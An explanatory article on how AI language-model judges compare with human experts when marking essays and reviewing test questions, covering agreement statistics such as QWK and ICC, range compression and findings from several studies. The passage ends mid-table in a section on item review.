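# AI judges of text and human experts: where their judgements of educational work and test material differ, and why

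## What is an AI judge, and how is it compared with an expert?

An AI judge is a large language model used to score, rank or criticise a text. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of writing to continue whatever text it receives. In education, the text may be a student's essay, a draft exam question or a lesson plan. Human experts have always done this work, but it takes them time and costs money, so a program that returns a mark in seconds appeals to universities with many scripts to mark. It is harder to check whether the marks are good, because no physical measurement shows whether an argument is clear or a question is fair. Researchers therefore compare the model's judgement with that of a human expert, usually an experienced teacher or examiner, and study where they differ.

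### From instructions to a mark

Marking an essay this way takes one message and one reply. The message contains the task, the essay and usually a rubric (the written criteria and score levels that a marker must apply). *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) used this method to have three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The prompt (the instructions that come before the essay) described the model as an experienced examiner at the student's own university and included the instruction "Mark the submission below on the institution's 0-100 scale." Optional sections followed in a fixed order: the rubric, either in full or cut to one line per grade band; the share of earlier work that had earned each grade; a warning that AI markers tend to bunch their marks in the middle; and a procedure, such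 as choosing the grade band before the exact mark. Each assignment went in a fresh message so that earlier essays could not affect its mark. The model returned a mark, a statement of confidence that proved uninformative, and a probability for each mark the university permits.

Corsi's team told the models to leave their reasoning out of the reply. Users who want to check a mark, or pass something on to the student, also ask for reasons. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible outputs: a result (a score, ranking or label), an explanation of it, and feedback for improving the text. A judge may be given texts singly, in pairs or as a list, with or without a model answer. Williamson notes in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exams regulator, Ofqual, that even experts cannot fully trace how such a model arrives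 at its mark, so an explanation that sounds sensible may not describe how the model produced the mark.

Older essay-scoring software used a statistical model, fitted to human-marked essays, to predict examiners' marks from features of the text such as length or vocabulary. A prompted language model can mark essays using only the rubric, so it is easy to apply to a new question, but its marks are not fitted to those of any particular examiners.

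### What the rubric contains and what it leaves out

A holistic rubric gives one description for each level of performance, and the marker picks the one that best fits the whole essay. In Corsi and colleagues' short version of Cambridge's criteria, a First (the top degree class) calls for "excellent range and command of material, original critical analysis". An analytic rubric has separate levels for qualities such as argument, use of sources and structure, and the marker combines the results. Some prompts in the same study imitated analytic marking by having the model weigh each of the university's named criteria before giving a single mark.

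For a comparison with experts, the form of the rubric may matter less than how much of the judgement it spells out. An explicit criterion, such as "the essay cites at least three sources", is stated fully enough for a marker to check it against the text alone. A contextual judgement needs knowledge of the reader, the purpose or the setting that is not in the text or the rubric. For example, only a marker who knows the course can tell whether a striking point in a first-year essay is original or came straight from a lecture.

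Judgements of test questions also divide into those that apply an explicit criterion and those that depend on context. An item is a single test question with its passage, answer options and key (the option that counts as correct), and it is meant to measure a construct, the knowledge or skill that the test is about. *Prompting Strategies for Language Model-Based Item Generation in K-12 Education* (2025) describes experts checking questions about word structure against a short list of explicit criteria, including that the keyed answer is plainly right and that no other reading makes a second option right. The Hawaiian-language assessment in *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (2025) gives an example of contextual judgement. Staff there used AI tools to investigate questions that stronger pupils tended to get wrong. The tools could show where an item was failing,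 but the staff found that the AI's reading of certain grammatical points lacked the figurative, layered meaning of the Hawaiian. Explaining why a question misled able pupils would take someone who understands the language as they do.

The line between what a reviewer can check on the page and what depends on context is not clean. The word-structure checklist also covers distractors, the wrong options, which should resemble the right answer closely enough to make pupils think. How tempting an option is depends on what pupils of that age get wrong, so reading the page may not be enough to judge it. Working arrangements don't follow the line exactly either. According to *Exploring AI-Enabled Test Practice, Affect, and Test Outcomes in Language Assessment* (2025), the Duolingo English Test starts with automated checks of language and social appropriateness, and human experts then look for content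 that might disadvantage some groups of test-takers. The same experts also check facts, which depends little on context.

*JuICE* (2026), a collection of errors in AI-written stories, ideas and advice that native speakers have confirmed, makes a similar distinction for cultural mistakes. Thin errors are checkable mistakes of fact or grammar, while thick errors are faults of connotation, fit, tone or omission that a local reader notices. A fact-checker could pass a story set in Bangladesh that sends its character to a coffee shop, where locals would expect a roadside tea stall, or a story set in Indonesia that presents jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

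### Repeatability, agreement and validity

Repeatability is how closely a judge's scores match when it judges the same text again. Agreement is how closely one judge's scores match another's. Validity is how far a score reflects the quality it ought to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues criticise research on AI judges for concentrating on consistency and leaving validity relatively unexplored. This focus is understandable, since consistency is much the easiest of these to test by running the judge again and comparing the scores.

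Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 of their assignments five times each. On an index where 1 means identical marks every time, the models scored between 0.968 and 0.999. Against human marks, the same models scored between 0.37 and 0.39 on QWK, an agreement measure explained below, where 1 is perfect agreement. So a judge can be almost perfectly consistent and still give most essays a different mark from the examiner's.

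Language models can vary their output from run to run even at the settings meant to prevent it, as Williamson points out, and small changes to the instructions can also change the scores. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, test for this by adding typing errors, stray line breaks and synonyms to the prompt. They compare the judge with humans only if it passes this test. That order seems right, because if a misplaced line break changes the scores, a comparison with an expert partly measures the effect of the line break.

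(Correction: the last sentence above should read "The order makes sense: if a misplaced line break shifts the marks, a comparison with an expert partly measures the line break.")

Repeated marking cannot establish that an AI judge's marks are valid. Marking the same work twice can reveal random error, but not systematic error, which pushes the marks the same way each time. Agreement with human markers is better evidence of validity, but it is not conclusive. Corsi and colleagues recall research which found that older scoring software could match human marks while rewarding length and sophisticated vocabulary instead of the qualities being assessed. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) add in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* that a model and the humans it is compared with may agree because similar biases affect both. Agreement alone, Williamson argues, supports only the claim that a system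 predicts human marks, which is partly why regulators want further evidence of validity.

### Four measures and ten essays

Researchers compare an AI mark with a human mark, called the reference mark. The invented example below has ten essays marked on a scale from 1 to 5, with the examiner's marks as the reference.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
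| Examiner | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| AI judge | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Exact agreement is the share of essays given identical marks, which here is four out of ten, or 40%. Adjacent agreement also counts marks that differ by no more than a set distance. With a distance of one mark, it is 100% here, so the choice of distance can make a judge look much better.

Rank correlation (usually Spearman's, written ρ) replaces each mark with its place in the order and measures how closely the two orders correspond. It runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for a reversed order. For these essays it is 0.91. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of earlier research, treats correlations as measures of association rather than agreement. Adding a mark to every AI score can change how closely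 the scores match the expert's, but it leaves the correlation unchanged.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the usual index of repeatability, and the figures of 0.968 to 0.999 above are ICCs. In its simplest form, it is the variance from real differences between essays divided by the sum of that variance and the variance from marking error. If the AI judge gives the ten essays exactly the same marks a second time, the error variance is zero and the ICC is 1. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies* counts ten ICC formulas. "Absolute agreement" versions treat a constant gap between two sets of marks as error, while "consistency" versions ignore it. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, found no consensus on which formula to use for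 repeated measurements, so an ICC reported without its formula is hard to interpret.

Research on essay marking relies most on quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, which corrects for chance and penalises large differences most:

QWK = 1 − Σ(w·O)/Σ(w·E), with w = (i − j)²/(k − 1)²

Here i is the examiner's score level, j is the AI judge's, and k is the number of levels, five in this case. The weight w is the penalty for a disagreement between i and j. O is the number of essays that received i from the examiner and j from the AI judge. E is the number expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each level. *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025) gives E as the number of essays the examiner scored i times the number the AI judge scored j, divided by the total number of essays. Σ means the sum over every pair of levels. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement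 expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance.

In the example, the examiner and the AI judge differ by one level on six essays. Each of these carries a penalty of 1/16, so Σ(w·O) is 6/16, or 0.375. The examiner gave two 1s and the AI judge gave three 4s, so by chance 2 × 3 ÷ 10 = 0.6 essays would get a 1 from the examiner and a 4 from the AI judge, at a penalty of 9/16 each. Multiplying the expected number of essays by the penalty for every pair of scores, and adding the results, gives a chance term of 1.625. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.375/1.625, or 0.77.

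Despite that respectable-looking result, the AI judge did not match the examiner's mark on any essay that the examiner marked 1 or 5, and the spread of its marks (their standard deviation) is only 0.55 times the examiner's. This is range compression, in which marks bunch towards the middle, so that weak work is overrated and strong work is underrated. Running the judge again would not reveal the problem, because the same four students would get the same marks.

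*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) approximates QWK as the ordinary correlation between the two judges' marks, multiplied by a factor that falls below 1 when the marks differ in spread or average. For the ten essays, the correlation is 0.91 and the factor is 0.84, and their product is 0.77. If the AI judge were also lenient, meaning that it tended to give higher ratings than the comparison judges, and raised each of its marks by one, the correlation would stay at 0.91 but QWK would fall to 0.56.

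QWK can also be misleadingly low. Suppose an examiner gives nine essays a 3 and one a 4, and the AI judge does the same but picks a different essay for the 4. They agree exactly on 80% of the essays, but QWK is −0.11. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reported adjacent agreement alongside QWK because both human and AI marks in its data bunched near the average. *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* (Albatarni and Elsayed, 2026) shows that the number of essays, the balance of marks and the length of the scale can all make QWK unstable or misleading. It recommends variants of Gwet's AC2, another chance-corrected measure.

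### Why the yardstick is another human

An essay has no true mark against which to check an AI judge. Without the AI, a student would receive one examiner's mark, and a second examiner might well have given a different one. Agreement between two human examiners is therefore the natural standard for the AI. If two trained examiners reach a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.7 with each other, it makes little sense to require the AI to reach 0.9 with one of them.

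Researchers often compare an AI judge with the average of two human marks, which contains less random error than a single mark and is therefore easier to agree with. Uto shows the effect by modelling each human mark as a true score plus random error. In a simulation with a scale from 0 to 10 and fairly noisy markers (an error with a standard deviation of 2), two humans agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.68. A marker exactly as error-prone as one human could expect about 0.75 against the average of the two, and a perfect predictor of the true score reached 0.89. An AI judge that scored 0.72 against the average would therefore exceed the agreement between the two humans, but it would be a worse marker than either of them.

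The calculation assumes that the markers' errors are independent, so it cannot detect a bias they share. When human markers barely agree on how to rank essays, as with the physics essays in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), an AI judge can come close to the average human mark by reproducing the overall distribution of marks, without telling good essays from bad.

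Agreement also depends on which humans the AI judge is compared with. Bavaresco and colleagues compared 11 models with human judges across 20 collections of language tasks, and on graded ratings every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. High agreement with non-experts is therefore weak evidence that a model would agree with examiners.

The same QWK can result from different kinds of disagreement. Two examiners differ partly because of individual quirks, so a student who is unlucky with one may be lucky with the next. An AI judge and an examiner also differ partly because of the examiner's quirks, but there may be a systematic difference between them too, as Williamson reports from testing-industry guidance. If one model with a compressed scale marks a whole year group, every outstanding essay is liable to lose marks.

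## How closely do AI marks for essays match human marks?

In most recent tests, AI marks follow human marks only loosely. The models tend to give good essays higher marks than weak ones, but the gap is much smaller than it is with human markers. Agreement varies widely between sets of essays, and in at least one large study the AI judges agreed with examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other.

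### The same models at three universities

The psychology assignments described earlier come from OpRaise, a Cambridge-led project on AI in university assessment. The project's *AI in University Assessment* gave the main results in May 2026, and Corsi and colleagues published a fuller analysis in October. The essays came from 125 volunteers, who had submitted them for formal assessment between 2022 and 2025. Cambridge's essays were from invigilated exams, Manchester Metropolitan's were coursework, and Nottingham's were a mixture of the two.

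The researchers tried 27 versions of the prompt on a fifth of the essays and kept the best version for each of three models, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the May results for a weighted average of the three models' marks. This average did about as well as the best single model at each university.

| University | Essays | Same degree class as human | Average gap (marks out of 100) | QWK | Rank correlation |
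|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

At Manchester Metropolitan, the AI mark fell in the wrong degree class for about two essays in three. Each class is a broad band of marks (a First starts at 70, an upper second at 60).

The models were far more consistent with themselves (0.97 to 1.00 on repeat marking), and Gemini returned the identical mark 99% of the time. The three models also agreed well with one another, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91. That figure slightly overstates their agreement because it describes the reliability of the three models' average. The equivalent for one model against another is about 0.77, which is fairer to compare with the QWKs in the table. All three models chose the same degree class for only 56% of essays.

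Agreement between models was a poor guide to agreement with humans. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they matched the human marks worst. Corsi and colleagues also found that on 63% of essays, all three models marked higher than the human or all three marked lower, when independent errors would have produced about 19%. They conclude that the models share their mistakes, which would explain why averaging their marks helped so little. Some of these mistakes may be the examiners', though, because three accurate models will all appear to err in the same direction when an examiner misjudges an essay.

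Each essay had only one moderated human mark, so OpRaise took its benchmark for agreement between human markers from older research. In a 1997 study of British psychology degrees that Corsi and colleagues cite, correlations between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units. Another study, of pairs of examiners who marked without seeing each other's marks, found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72. GPT-5.4's rank correlation of 0.67 at Cambridge lies within both ranges, and OpRaise describes agreement there as close to what one would expect between two human markers. The individual models reached only 0.43 to 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.34 to 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan, below both ranges. The benchmark is so wide that matching it is a modest achievement, and without a second independent mark for each essay, it is unknown where in it these examiners would fall.

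The same models did much better at Cambridge than elsewhere. The researchers suspected that the range of grades was the reason, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), since a model that gives everyone a middling mark will do best where most students earn one. The October analysis largely contradicts this explanation. Nottingham had the narrowest spread of marks, yet its QWK was well below Cambridge's. The average error at Manchester Metropolitan was 3.1 marks larger than at Cambridge, and giving the two universities the same mix of grades would remove only 0.4 marks of that difference. Even among essays that staff had marked in the 60s, the error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. Nor did the type of assessment predict the size of the error within a university. The assignments, the students' writing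 and the human marking all remain possible causes, and the study could not separate them. To know how well a model would mark its essays, a university will have to test the model on them.

### School essays with two human marks

*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) used essays from two collections. The first set was 3,352 essays by American pupils in grades 7 to 10 from ASAP, a public collection. Two people had marked each of these essays, so their marks could be compared directly. The second set was 1,917 essays by undergraduates learning English, from a collection called DREsS. Six models marked both sets using the rubric: GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and three generations of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models.

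The two human markers reached a QWK of 0.72 with each other on both ASAP writing tasks. The best model's agreement with the human marks was 0.30 on one task and 0.20 on the other. The highest figure for any model was 0.34, on DREsS, but those essays had only one human score each, so there is no human agreement to compare it with.

Llama 3 was better at telling good essays from bad ones than its QWK of 0.30 might suggest, since its marks had an ordinary correlation of 0.57 with the human marks. The difference suggests that its marks were too high or too low overall, or in too narrow a range. GPT-3.5 was much worse at telling the essays apart, with a correlation of 0.12 on the same task. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 mini had a lower QWK than GPT-4.1 on two of the three sets of essays, though this is not a clean test of progress because a "mini" model is a reduced version. Showing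 the models two marked examples brought modest gains on some sets and none on others.

### Bunched marks

All of these results show range compression, meaning that the AI marks were less spread out than the human marks. In the OpRaise data, the spread of the AI marks ranged from 0.47 of the human spread (Gemini at Cambridge) to 0.82 (Claude at Nottingham). On average, the models' marks were close to the human marks for essays that humans had marked between 60 and 64, but 11.6 marks higher for essays below 50 and 11.9 marks lower for Firsts. If a human marker put two essays ten marks apart, the models typically put them only two and a half to three marks apart.

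Some of this would happen with any second marker. An essay that one examiner places ten marks above the average probably owes part of that to luck or to the examiner's taste, so the next examiner will tend to place it lower. If the two examiners use the same spread of marks and correlate at 0.6, roughly the middle of the range for examiners who mark independently, the next examiner will put the essay about six marks above the average. OpRaise's models put it at most three above. On these assumptions, ordinary disagreement accounts for around half of the shortfall, and the models' tendency to mark close to the average accounts for the rest. The models' effect is therefore smaller than the raw gaps of nearly 12 marks suggest, but a student with a First would still lose several marks by having a model as the second marker.

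Corsi and colleagues warned the models that AI markers bunch their marks, but the warning improved no model's accuracy and made Claude's slightly worse. Giving the models the university's full rubric did not improve their accuracy either, and it raised Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks.

Correcting Claude's marks afterwards only partly worked. Claude was harsh overall, and adding 3.9 to each mark raised its QWK from 0.39 to 0.46 and cut its average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7. Stretching its marks to match the human spread raised QWK further, to 0.49. But stretching magnifies mistakes as well as real differences between essays, and the average error rose to 7.6 marks, worse than with no correction.

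*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) found even stronger compression. The researchers chose 50 first-year bioscience essays to cover a wide range of marks. Two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, marked each essay on seven criteria, which the researchers combined into an overall mark. They tried four arrangements: the rubric alone, the rubric with all the essays in one continuous chat, and two that added examples of human marks, one with the markers' feedback and one without.

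On average, the AI marks were fairly close to the human marks. The human mean was 66.1, and the AI means ranged from 3.6 marks below it to 7.3 above. Agreement on individual essays was much worse, with overall AI marks ranging from 24 below the human mark to 21 above. The researchers' statistical model predicts that ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50 and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80. Marks were most tightly bunched in the continuous chat, and adding human marks and feedback helped only modestly and unevenly.

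Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) gives the largest gap "at the individual essay level" as 40 marks. That was on a single criterion, organisation, and the overall marks never differed by so much. Each essay had only one human marker, so the caution about luck and taste applies here too. But luck and taste can hardly explain a predicted difference of only one mark between a bare lower second and an outstanding First.

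Mathew's team tested different models on essays by younger writers and also found that the models generally overrated low-scoring essays and underrated high-scoring ones. The pattern was less regular on one of the ASAP tasks, where most models were a little harsh at all score levels. Kay and colleagues also cite research on English learners' essays in which AI and human marks matched best for the weakest work, so compression need not be equally strong at both ends of the scale.

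### When even the repeat marks disagree

AI models often give the same work similar marks each time, but not always. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025) had five models mark 67 project proposals from a master's course in psychology in Milan. The students wrote 2,500 to 3,000 words in Italian on a scheme to improve mental well-being. Each model marked every proposal three times on coherence, originality, pertinence and feasibility, for a total out of 30.

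Agreement with the human marks was no better than chance, with QWKs between −0.04 and 0.02. The models also failed to reproduce their own rankings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when repeated rankings are more alike, was between 0.13 and 0.42 for total marks, compared with an average of about 0.33 for three unrelated rankings.

Yet each model's average error hardly changed from one run to the next, so a check on averages would have missed the instability. The instability was probably due to how little the models distinguished between the proposals. The human totals had a standard deviation of 2.2, while the models' totals, averaged over three runs, had standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.8. When nearly every proposal gets about the same mark, a one-mark difference between runs is enough to change the ranking. Gaggioli's team also let the models vary their output slightly,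 whereas OpRaise used the setting that minimises variation.

A small average error can be misleading. The DeepSeek model came closest to the human totals, missing by 1.7 marks on average, but it gave at least half of the proposals an average of exactly 27. Its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 2.4, while giving every student the human average would have produced an error of about 2.2.

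This is weak evidence about AI marking in general. The human marks were bunched near the top of the scale, which left little variation for any judge to match. The course also kept no record of which marker had scored which proposal, so the human markers' agreement with each other is unknown and may also have been poor.

### Vocabulary, length and small mistakes

To see what the marks track, Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each OpRaise essay, including length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity. The human marks correlated reliably with five of these features, and the combined AI mark with 20. OpRaise reports that the models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, had more complex sentences, used a greater range of words and had more words that connect ideas. These effects were mostly small, and the strongest was for vocabulary. The same relationships were close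 to zero for human marks.

The contrast is probably real, but the count of 20 against five exaggerates it. An average of three models' marks is less noisy than one examiner's mark, so it will correlate more strongly with almost anything. The pattern also did not hold at Nottingham, where the AI mark had the stronger correlation for only 14 of the 33 features, against 29 at Manchester Metropolitan.

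Mathew and colleagues seem to contradict OpRaise on length, finding that models were generous to short, underdeveloped essays. In the worst disagreements, the models often gave such an essay credit for addressing the question, even when its argument was thin and the human markers had scored it very low. At the top of the scale, the models were harsher than the humans and pointed to small slips. Every essay with full human marks contained errors that a grammar checker could detect, most often in spelling. The researchers add that they cannot establish from their data whether tolerance of small errors drove the human marks.

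The two findings on length are compatible, because the studies compared different things and used different writers. OpRaise measured how strongly marks rise with length. Mathew's team checked whether AI marks were above or below human marks on essays that humans had scored low, which tended to be short. The ASAP essays averaged about 410 words on one task and 190 on the other. At that age and length, a pupil who writes more has usually developed the argument further, and human scores rose steeply with length. Undergraduates can mostly fill the space available, so an examiner learns little from length. A model that gives moderate credit for length in both settings would therefore seem to overvalue it at university and undervalue it at school. Compression also raises the AI marks of short essays in ASAP, because it lifts the marks of weak essays, and the weak essays there were the short ones.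 Neither study tested the effect of length directly by lengthening or shortening an essay to see whether its mark changed.

Mathew's team also checked whether the models' marks fitted their written comments. They used another language program to sort the comments into praise and criticism of qualities such as organisation or grammar. Essays with high AI marks received more praise and those with low marks more criticism, most clearly on DREsS. The qualities that seemed to affect the marks differed between models. Praise for ideas best predicted GPT-4.1's marks on one ASAP task, while criticism of spelling, grammar and style best predicted GPT-3.5's. This consistency makes the feedback easier to use, but it also means that a teacher who reads the comments to check a mark will find support for it even if the mark is wrong.

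### Language criteria and content criteria

If models respond strongly to the surface of a text, they should match teachers better on spelling than on plot. Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can AI grade your essays?* with 20 stories by German pupils in Years 7 and 8. Thirty-seven teachers rated the stories on ten criteria, with about five teachers per story, and five models each rated them ten times on the same criteria. The table gives rank correlations with the teachers' average for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, the two models that came closest to the teachers overall.

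| Criterion | Kind | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | Language | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Direct speech and inner monologue | Language | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Imagery and description | Language | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Expression and sentence structure | Language | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Conclusion | Content | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Headline | Content | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Plot logic | Content | 0.59 | 0.61 |
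| Main part | Content | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Introduction | Content | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Overall judgement | Both | 0.58 | 0.74 |

On average the models did better on language than on content. Spelling, the easiest criterion to check, was GPT-4o's best and o1's joint best. The models were also more lenient than the teachers, mainly on content. For plot logic, o1 gave an average of 5.2 out of 6 and the teachers gave 3.9, but o1 was slightly stricter than the teachers on spelling. The teachers' overall judgements depended heavily on the main part of the story, while GPT-4o's depended more on spelling and imagery. *AI as Essay Grader* (2025), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, adds that once GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had judged an essay overall, they often gave it similar scores on every criterion, so their ten scores were less informative than they appeared.

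The two downloadable models in the study, Llama 3 and Mixtral, were too inconsistent to be useful as markers. Their repeat scores had intraclass correlations of about zero, compared with 0.73 to 0.84 for OpenAI's models.

Twenty stories are too few to support fine distinctions, since a correlation of 0.61 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The table also doesn't show a clean split between language and content, because o1 matched the teachers well on headlines and conclusions. Teachers may also disagree with each other more about whether an introduction "builds up the suspense" than about whether the spelling is sound, which would lower any judge's correlation with their marks for introductions.

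In Kay and colleagues' study of British bioscience essays, the largest average gap was on content, where GPT-4o gave 16.1 marks more than the human markers in one arrangement. ChatGPT came closer to the human averages on the reflective parts of the assignment, in which students justified their choices and described their research strategy. The researchers had expected the opposite. This does not show that ChatGPT judged reflection well, because a model's average mark can be close to the human average even when the model ranks the students badly.

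Gaggioli and colleagues offer more support for a divide between qualities that can be judged from the text alone and those that depend on context. Their five models agreed moderately with one another about coherence and originality, but hardly at all about pertinence and feasibility, which require knowledge of the course and of what would work in practice. Part of that result is an artefact, because three of the models gave every proposal full marks for pertinence, so their scores gave no ranking to compare.

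### Studies that found close agreement

*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. The study used 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, which are practice versions of the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer independently. The models received the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction to mark it.

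On the English questions, GPT-5.5's average QWK with the two examiners was 0.75, while the examiners' QWK with each other was 0.65 (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.04 to 0.14). The best models also agreed with the examiners slightly more than the examiners agreed with each other in maths (0.86 against 0.84) and science (0.74 against 0.69). This is possible because the examiners' marks contain random error. If two examiners' marks correlate at 0.65 and their errors are independent, a perfect judge's marks would correlate at about 0.81 (the square root of 0.65) with each examiner's. GPT-5.5's result is plausible for a judge that makes fewer random errors than a single examiner but is still some way from perfect.

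The results call for caution because the researchers work for Medly AI, the company whose mock exams supplied the answers, and the English result rests on 899 answers to only eight questions. The paper also gives only each model's average harshness, with no breakdown by essay quality, and a QWK of 0.75 does not rule out compression, as the ten-essay example showed.

Still, the study used real pupils' answers and a proper human benchmark, so its result needs explaining. The model can't be the whole reason, because GPT-5.5 is a close successor to the GPT-5.4 that did poorly on coursework from Manchester. The task probably matters more. GCSE answers respond to a standard question, and the mark scheme divides the marks in advance. For example, a 40-mark creative writing question gives 24 for content and organisation and 16 for technical accuracy, each with its own level descriptions. OpRaise's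 essays came from 87 assignments, and the models marked them against general university standards. Fox and colleagues also sampled pupils across the full range of attainment, and pupils who differ widely are easier to rank. That helps examiners as much as models, so it may explain the high QWKs but not the models' lead. The task is harder to blame for the contrast with Mathew's school essays, which is more likely due to the older and smaller models used there.

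*LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) also reports a favourable result, from comparing GPT-5's marks with a human marker's on questions tied to a school curriculum. The weighted kappa was 0.64, and a concordance coefficient, which penalises differences in level and spread as well as in order, was 0.81. Asking the model directly for a mark worked better than a pipeline that split the marking into steps. The study had no second human marker, so it is hard to say how 0.64 compares with the agreement between two humans.

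How closely AI and human marks match can depend on whether the written rules settle how to mark an answer. Akarajaradwong (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave three trained examiners and 26 models the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam, along with the official grading regulation and a model answer. The regulation settled how to mark ten of the answers, and all 29 judges gave those similar marks. The examiners split on the other five, and none of the 26 models sided with the examiner in the minority. Over all 15 answers, three leading models agreed with each other at 0.77 on an index where 1 is perfect, while the examiners agreed at only 0.36. Choosing the model that best matched the average examiner would therefore produce a judge that reliably sides with the majority. An exam board may want that, but a high agreement figure can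 hide the fact that a qualified examiner's reading is entirely missing from the model's marks.

No single figure can represent AI marking as a whole, because the tasks, models and benchmarks vary too much. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* reviewed 65 studies up to August 2025 and found agreement with human raters ranging from a QWK of 0.00 to 0.97, mostly above 0.30. Its team did not calculate an average, partly because some studies had published only their best result. Fifty-five of the studies used language-learning tasks, where the mark depends largely on the quality of the writing, and only seven tested knowledge of a subject such as physics.

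## What do experts find in test questions that AI reviewers miss?

AI reviewers often find no fault in test questions that experts would reject or send back for revision. The size of this gap is hard to estimate because experts differ widely in how many faults they report, and so do the models.

### What an item reviewer checks

The most basic check is that the keyed answer is right and, if the question allows only one answer, that every other option is wrong. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test for AI models, a question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits some particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but one of the supposedly wrong options is "does not change", which means the same thing.

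A reviewer also checks the wording for anything that could mislead a pupil who knows the answer, such as a vague "mostly" or a "not" that is easy to overlook. Questions can also contain clues that help pupils who don't know the answer. For example, the correct option may be much longer than the others, repeat a word from the question or be the only one that fits the question's grammar.

It is harder to check whether a question measures the intended construct. If a pupil can answer a critical-thinking question by finding the right sentence in the passage, the question mostly measures reading. A question may also be unfair if it puts some pupils at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the construct, for instance by taking one culture's view of a subject for granted.

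Educators have long had written rules about answer keys, wording and clues, and one widely used list has 19. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, a review of 14 studies, Moore and Diana (2026) warn that such rules do not cover every aspect of quality. Fairness, fit with the curriculum and the level of thinking a question demands all need separate evidence.

### Twenty-four questions, one expert and four models

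*STAIR-AIG* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared an expert's reviews of 24 AI-written draft items with those of four OpenAI models. The items were for a critical-thinking test for pupils in grades 7 and 8, and came from MACAT, a company that sells such tests and employs one of the researchers. Eighteen were multiple-choice, each with a passage, a question and ten options. The other six were fill-in-the-blank, with six options each. MACAT's real tests offer four and three options respectively, but the researchers wanted reviewers to have plenty to choose from.

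The expert, a specialist in critical thinking, rated each passage, question and option, and then the item overall. A rating of 1 meant "discard", 2 meant "revise" and 3 meant "usable with minimal edits or none". The models received the same scale, similar instructions and no rated examples. The table gives average ratings, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Part of the item | Expert | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
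|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: overall | 2.22 (0.65) | 2.61 (0.50) | 2.56 (0.51) | 2.28 (0.46) | 2.82 (0.39) |
| Multiple choice: passage | 2.39 (0.70) | 2.78 (0.43) | 2.67 (0.49) | 2.78 (0.43) | 2.94 (0.24) |
| Multiple choice: question | 2.11 (0.58) | 2.61 (0.50) | 2.61 (0.50) | 2.11 (0.58) | 2.89 (0.32) |
| Multiple choice: options | 2.70 (0.29) | 2.80 (0.30) | 2.60 (0.54) | 2.81 (0.35) | 3.00 (0.00) |
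| Fill-in: overall | 2.17 (0.41) | 3.00 (0.00) | 2.67 (0.52) | 2.17 (0.41) | 3.00 (0.00) |
| Fill-in: passage | 1.67 (1.03) | 3.00 (0.00) | 2.83 (0.41) | 2.83 (0.41) | 3.00 (0.00) |
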